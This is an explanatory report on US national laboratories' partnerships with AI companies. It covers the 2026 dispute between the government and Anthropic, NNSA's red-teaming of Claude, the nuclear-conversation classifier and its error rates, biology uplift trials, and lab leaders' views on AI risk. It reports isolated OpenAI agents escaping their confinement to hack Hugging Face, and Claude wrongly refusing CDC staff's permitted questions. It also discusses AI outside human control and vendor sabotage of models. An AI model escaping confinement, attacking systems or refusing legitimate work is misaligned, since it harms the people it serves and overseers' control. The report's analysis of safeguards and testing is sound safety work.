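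This was a more ordinary purchase than the Venado agreement. Livermore got a general assistant for everyone from physicists to accountants and became one of Anthropic's largest customers among the national laboratories. Neither the price nor the number of regular users appears to be public. The number of regular users would be more informative than the number of accounts, because an employee with access to Claude may never open it.

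### Pruet's worry about public science

Pruet supported these partnerships but was also uneasy about them. In his March 2025 interview with Dickman, he cited Vannevar Bush, the engineer who persuaded the government to keep funding science after the Second World War. By then physics needed machines that no university could afford, so the government paid for them, including the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and university scientists used them. Pruet thought AI now needed a similar arrangement. He said Venado had about 2,500 graphics processors, while a typical university might have 50 or 100.

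He then took up the alternative of letting private industry build the machines and waiting for everyone to benefit. If the country was not careful, he said, this could turn it into "a very different country". But he still called government work with the companies "the only possible path", because they were so far ahead and were investing so much.

Pruet did not explain in detail how private control would damage public science, but the most likely way is by restricting scientists' access to models. Oak Ridge and Argonne open their largest machines to outside scientists, but a company can reserve its best model for its own researchers, change the price, or withdraw a version that an experiment depends on.

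Pruet cited Venado as a public alternative that universities could use. But Los Alamos had announced two months earlier that it would move Venado to a classified network, which university researchers without security clearances cannot access. Vision, the unclassified machine that Los Alamos is due to receive, should be a better example.

Pruet also said that a nation "can't have somebody else control your AI". He was explaining why other countries want their own models, but a laboratory that rents its AI from a company has a similar problem. Eleven months later the President, not the company, cut the laboratories off from a supplier, which showed them how quickly they could lose one.

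### The order of 27 February 2026

DOE had no part in the original dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The talks broke down, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months to do so (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI*).

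Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. This created a second problem for the laboratories, because some of the organisations that run them also work for the military. Three days later, Buntz (2026) reported in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that defence contractors and federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude.

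Claude was then available throughout Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory in California, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026) that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether Livermore's staff lost access to Claude during the review.

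Besides conducting a review, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and it sent the company stop-work orders. The US District Court for the Northern District of California revealed these instructions in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The pause may have affected nuclear safety testing as well as office software. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, NNSA had been testing Claude for nuclear proliferation risks since April 2024 and had helped to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear matters. Nobody can test Claude without using it, so NNSA's instruction, taken literally, stopped the testing too. The public could still use Claude, and Anthropic said that more than a million people were signing up each day that week (O'Brien and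 Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). If the testing did stop, the government was no longer checking the model's nuclear knowledge just as the number of people using it jumped, which is hard to defend on security grounds whatever one thinks of Anthropic's contract terms.

### What the courts changed

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred the agencies from applying the President's order while the case continued. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the President's order, but left the agencies free to take any other lawful action. On 6 April the government told the court that it had restored access to Anthropic's products and directed contractors to reinstate the company's services, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic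 blacklisting blocked for now*. On paper, the interruption at NNSA lasted about five weeks. It is not publicly clear whether or when NNSA resumed its nuclear testing of Claude.

In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. But she ruled for the government on some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. NNSA's "pause" might count as an interim step, so it is uncertain how far the final judgment binds DOE directly.

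Anthropic lost a separate case a month later, on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain label by two votes to one, under a different rule from the one Lin had considered. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

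Together, these rulings mean that the President's order no longer prevents DOE and its laboratories from using Claude for their own work, though DOE can still choose another supplier. The weapons laboratories also do research for the Pentagon, and the September ruling probably prevents them from using Claude for that research.

The two courts also took different views of whether Anthropic could sabotage a model the Pentagon was using, a question that matters to any laboratory that relies on a company's model. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter, observe or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the appeals court's majority, wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design". Both could be right, since a company with no access to an installed model still decides how to train the next one.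 A laboratory can reduce that risk by testing each new version before installing it, but testing may not reveal everything.

Dependence can also take a milder form. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused to answer some questions from the agency's staff, and Anthropic had to help fix this. Laboratories that work on pathogens or nuclear weapons are likely to encounter similar refusals.

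Anthropic's troubles with the government continued after the injunction. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about hacking. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from all users. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, though only approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of its own new model at the administration's request.

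In 2026 the interruptions came mainly from the government. Keeping several suppliers would have protected a laboratory from the February order, but less well from the June restrictions, which affected both leading companies within weeks. A model installed on the laboratory's own computer, as on Venado, is harder to take away, but it goes out of date. The best models of December 2026 are far ahead of those OpenAI offered in January 2025, and Venado's value to the weapons laboratories depends on how often OpenAI replaces the models on it.

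## Testing models for weapons risk, and what the leaders say about AI's dangers

A company cannot find out by itself whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. To judge the model's answers, a tester has to know the right ones, and most of what weapon designers know is classified. The test questions can also reveal secrets, because an expert who asks about a particular material or dimension shows that it matters. If the model answers correctly, the transcript may be classified too. The testers therefore need security clearances, and the model has to run on a computer approved for classified work.

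### From red-teaming to a classifier

In April 2024 NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it give harmful help. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for a top-secret cloud, and believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also cover the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

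After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started building a defence, which Anthropic describes as follows:

1. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.
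3. Starting from NNSA's examples, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some harmful and some benign.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. The company made changes and repeated the test.
5. Anthropic then put the classifier to work on a percentage of real Claude traffic. It announced this in August 2025.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 synthetic prompts. Using them spared Anthropic from showing users' conversations to the government and NNSA from showing its secrets to Anthropic.

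### What 96 per cent accuracy means

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled the other 5.2 per cent as benign, according to a correction to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

These figures are consistent only if about 73 per cent of the 300 test prompts were harmful. That leaves around 80 benign prompts, too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of benign conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 80.

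False alarms matter because harmful requests are rare in real traffic. Suppose Claude has a million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are harmful. (These traffic figures are illustrative.) The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 and miss five. The number of innocent conversations it flagged would depend on its true false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
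|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 49% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 1% |

Even at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, reviewers would have to look at nearly 1,100 conversations to find the 95 concerning ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a classifier that labelled every conversation benign would score 99.99 per cent.

Once in use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. Anthropic cleared them with a second system, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because those prompts were deliberately alarming and a real proliferator would try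 to sound like a student.

The missed cases are harder to assess. Someone designing a weapon would need many conversations, and a person who finds wording that works can use it again. Two conversations in a row would therefore probably slip through more often than the 0.3 per cent or so expected if each had an independent 5.2 per cent chance.

### Whether the threat is real

Anthropic thanks NNSA and the "DOE national laboratories" for their help without naming any of the labs. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are the obvious candidates. The indicators, test prompts and red-teaming results are not public, so outsiders cannot check the accuracy figures. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

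Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, regards the exercise as security theatre. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarises her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude was not trained on nuclear secrets, she argues, it has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless.

In the 1960s, Livermore asked a few young physicists with new doctorates and no access to weapons secrets to design a nuclear bomb from public information. Within about three years they had a design that weapons experts judged credible. A model trained on the public literature might help someone else do the same, even if its training data included nothing classified.

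Khlaaf's argument is stronger if she means that having a design isn't enough to build a bomb. The hardest part is getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply. A classifier is an inexpensive safeguard against a small part of the problem. NNSA's year of red-teaming probably showed how much weapons information Claude could provide. Those results would do much to settle the argument, but they are secret.

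### Biological risk: Los Alamos and OpenAI

Biological weapons don't depend on a guarded material comparable to uranium. Most of the equipment is commercially available, and organisms multiply by themselves. Skill is one of the main obstacles to making a biological weapon, so the important test is whether a chatbot can coach a beginner through laboratory work.

OpenAI's first study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, did not test that. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students did a set of written tasks, some with GPT-4 and the internet and others with the internet alone. GPT-4 gave only a "mild uplift", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024).

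In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a follow-up in a real laboratory. OpenAI planned to have both experts and novices use GPT-4o, which could process images and respond in speech (OpenAI, 2024). In Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), Nick Generous, then a deputy group leader at Los Alamos, said he wanted to find any risks and reduce them "before they become a problem". Los Alamos had set up a group to assess AI risks and paid for the study from the laboratory's discretionary research budget.

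The published experiment was smaller than the plan. Volunteers in early trials found voice and video distracting, and ChatGPT kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The researchers switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model, and recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the volunteers had three days to insert DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and make them produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The task is harmless but uses techniques that an attacker might need.

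Three of the five volunteers with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, the o1 group would lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance alone. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which made the groups harder to compare. The paper calls the result "consistent with" uplift and treats the study as a pilot. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory's own summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), had made the stronger claim that the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills.

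A much larger trial, which did not involve the national laboratories, gives better evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory working through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with access to leading AI models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without, though the AI group tended to get further through the steps. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

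At OpenAI's June 2026 event, a speaker who was almost certainly Budil said the barrier to entry in biology was "essentially zero". That may be true of equipment, but about 94 per cent of the novices in the trial failed even with a full laboratory, so skill was still a high barrier in 2025. The trial used models that are now well over a year old, and somebody needs to repeat it with current ones.

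### The laboratories' place in federal testing

President Biden's 2023 order on AI gave DOE's laboratories a role in evaluating frontier models, and Los Alamos cited it when it announced the biology study. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order on testing, dated 2 June 2026, does not mention DOE, NNSA or the laboratories.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security to develop classified tests of models' ability to hack computers. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

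DOE could still take part, because the order provides for coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate", but it is hard to tell how much it does. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The NSA's deputy director would not identify the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

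A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. The memo proposes that outside research centres do the technical assessment, and names four that work for the Pentagon, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It leaves out Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which have the same legal status as those centres and already handle secrets, though their partnerships with AI companies make them less independent than the four.

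The order therefore leaves nuclear and biological testing to separate voluntary agreements like NNSA's with Anthropic. The government's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 showed how easily such an agreement can break down. Hacking is a reasonable priority given what models could do by mid-2026, but the weapons laboratories have rarer expertise in other areas.

### What the leaders say about danger

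At the June 2026 event, the moderators asked both directors for the biggest opportunity and the biggest threat that AI presents for national security. Budil worried daily that her own laboratory, Livermore, was "still too slow" even though it was changing very fast. She said it lacked the right equipment and had trained its staff to be deliberate and conservative. She thought that culture had developed for good reasons but no longer suited the times.

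Budil also seems to have been the speaker who wanted the laboratories to study harmful uses of AI and propose reasonable safeguards without slowing innovation. The speaker expected some bad outcomes whatever the laboratories did, because irresponsible people control some of the models. Budil put unusual weight on resilience, arguing that an attacker would have much less to gain if the country could produce a treatment for an engineered disease within days or weeks.

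Mason was more concerned with rival countries. Scientific advances make further advances easier, he said, so small differences grow. A country that improved 3 per cent a year faster than its rival would be about 80 per cent ahead after 20 years. Mason credited this kind of growth with helping to defeat the Soviet Union. He saw AI as either an opportunity for the United States to repeat that growth or a risk that another country would.

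He also expected foreign weapons programmes to become harder to watch, because AI lets researchers skip steps that intelligence agencies used to notice. The only way he knew to avoid surprise was "pushing as hard as we can" to use AI in the United States. He also worried about education, because physicists learn by solving problems and he did not know how the country would train experts once AI could solve all the problems. A shortage of experts would eventually affect model testing too, which depends on people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

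In his March 2025 interview with Dickman, Pruet agreed that AI might give a nation a decisive advantage and said the pace of change made him feel "like we're behind". But he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with treating AI as a traditional arms race, because many people he respected thought it posed enormous risks for humanity. He cited credible reports that China's leaders had reached the same view, and thought new international agreements might be the only way to manage the danger. His colleague Earl Lawrence, who led a large AI project at Los Alamos, said in a companion article by Dickman (2025) in *What and Why* that the technology had "scary parts" that the laboratory understood better than most.

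The other leaders' views are harder to establish. Stevens has treated risk mainly as a reason for the government to have its own expertise. Spears's questions at the June event are a poor guide to what he thinks. Gracio and Streiffer are enthusiastic about the Genesis Mission, but that doesn't show how worried they are in private. McGill could have meant his comparison with the Manhattan Project as either a promise or a warning.

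### The Los Alamos paper on security

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the fullest argument about AI's dangers from anyone in this group. It appeared in November 2025, when Generous worked in the laboratory's National Security AI Office. The paper lists Pruet as a guest scientist, and his probable move to OpenAI is relevant to its recommendation of closer partnerships with AI companies.

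Its central claim is that the weapons and defences the United States plans to buy cannot keep the country secure by themselves. Defence planners assume that science will advance at a roughly predictable rate while a weapon is being built and used. The new Columbia-class submarines, for example, will serve until late this century. AI has already proved such forecasts wrong. At the pace of progress between 1994 and 2016, scientists would not have matched the AI system AlphaFold's accuracy in predicting protein structures until the 2070s.

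The paper then compares the cost of research by people and by AI. Six mathematicians looking for a way to break a code might produce one promising idea a year, for around a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidates for a few hundred dollars. Each AI attempt is roughly three million times cheaper, so it can be worth making even if it is far less likely to succeed. This works only where checking an answer is cheap, as it is in code-breaking and some explosives design. A country with enough computers could search for weaknesses in American defences on a huge scale, and the United States would not know what such a search could find unless it ran one too.

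Generous and colleagues describe four ways in which deterrence could fail:

- An enemy finds a way to stop the United States from striking back.
- An attack leaves no clear evidence of who was responsible.
- A crisis escalates too fast or in unfamiliar ways, perhaps because one country attacks another's AI data centres.
- The attacker is an AI outside human control, which may not care about retaliation.

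For the first problem, they favour preparing many different kinds of weapon, but admit this could start "a destabilizing arms race". For escalation, they want norms and possibly treaties on military AI. For uncontrolled AI, they propose studying it on a computer cut off from all networks, preparing emergency teams, and no longer training models on the methods used to catch them.

They have no satisfactory answer to small groups using AI to make weapons. They write that safeguards on models are "notoriously brittle" and that the United States cannot control what other countries release. The nuclear classifier's narrow coverage is therefore a more serious limit than its error rate. It protects only Claude, so a determined user can switch to a model without one.

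The paper's main practical proposal is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing centre at the laboratories where AI agents would look for both threats and defences. The case for it rests partly on a guess that rivals already make tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, or soon will, but the paper gives no evidence for that number. It also acknowledges that AI was not yet known to have produced a discovery that could undermine American military superiority.

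Later events have supported the warning about uncontrolled AI more strongly. According to FAS, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated a large hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The hack was far from a threat to the state, but it was the kind of behaviour the paper had proposed that the laboratories study.

### Whether moving faster makes the country safer

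Mason and Pruet agree more than their language suggests. Both want the laboratories to use the best models heavily, and both think the United States has to explore what AI can do in order to know what a rival might do. But Mason wants to move faster in response, while Pruet doubts that countries can manage the danger by moving faster without some agreement between them.

The answer depends partly on what the laboratories speed up. Budil's complaint is mostly about adopting existing tools, which adds little to the danger if the staff check the results. Faster model testing would almost certainly help. NNSA and Anthropic took about 16 months to get from the first red-teaming to a working classifier, and by then Anthropic had released several successors to Claude 3 Sonnet. Using AI to search for new weapons is much riskier, because a discovery can leak and rivals will start their own search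 if they suspect one.

The bigger disagreement is about China. If China would press ahead whatever the United States did, holding back would only give it the compounding advantage that Mason fears. If its leaders are as worried as Pruet believed, each country's haste pushes the other to move faster, and an agreement could leave both safer. But if Mason is right that AI makes foreign research harder to watch, an agreement to limit that research would also be harder to verify, and the November 2025 paper calls for treaties without explaining how anyone would check compliance.
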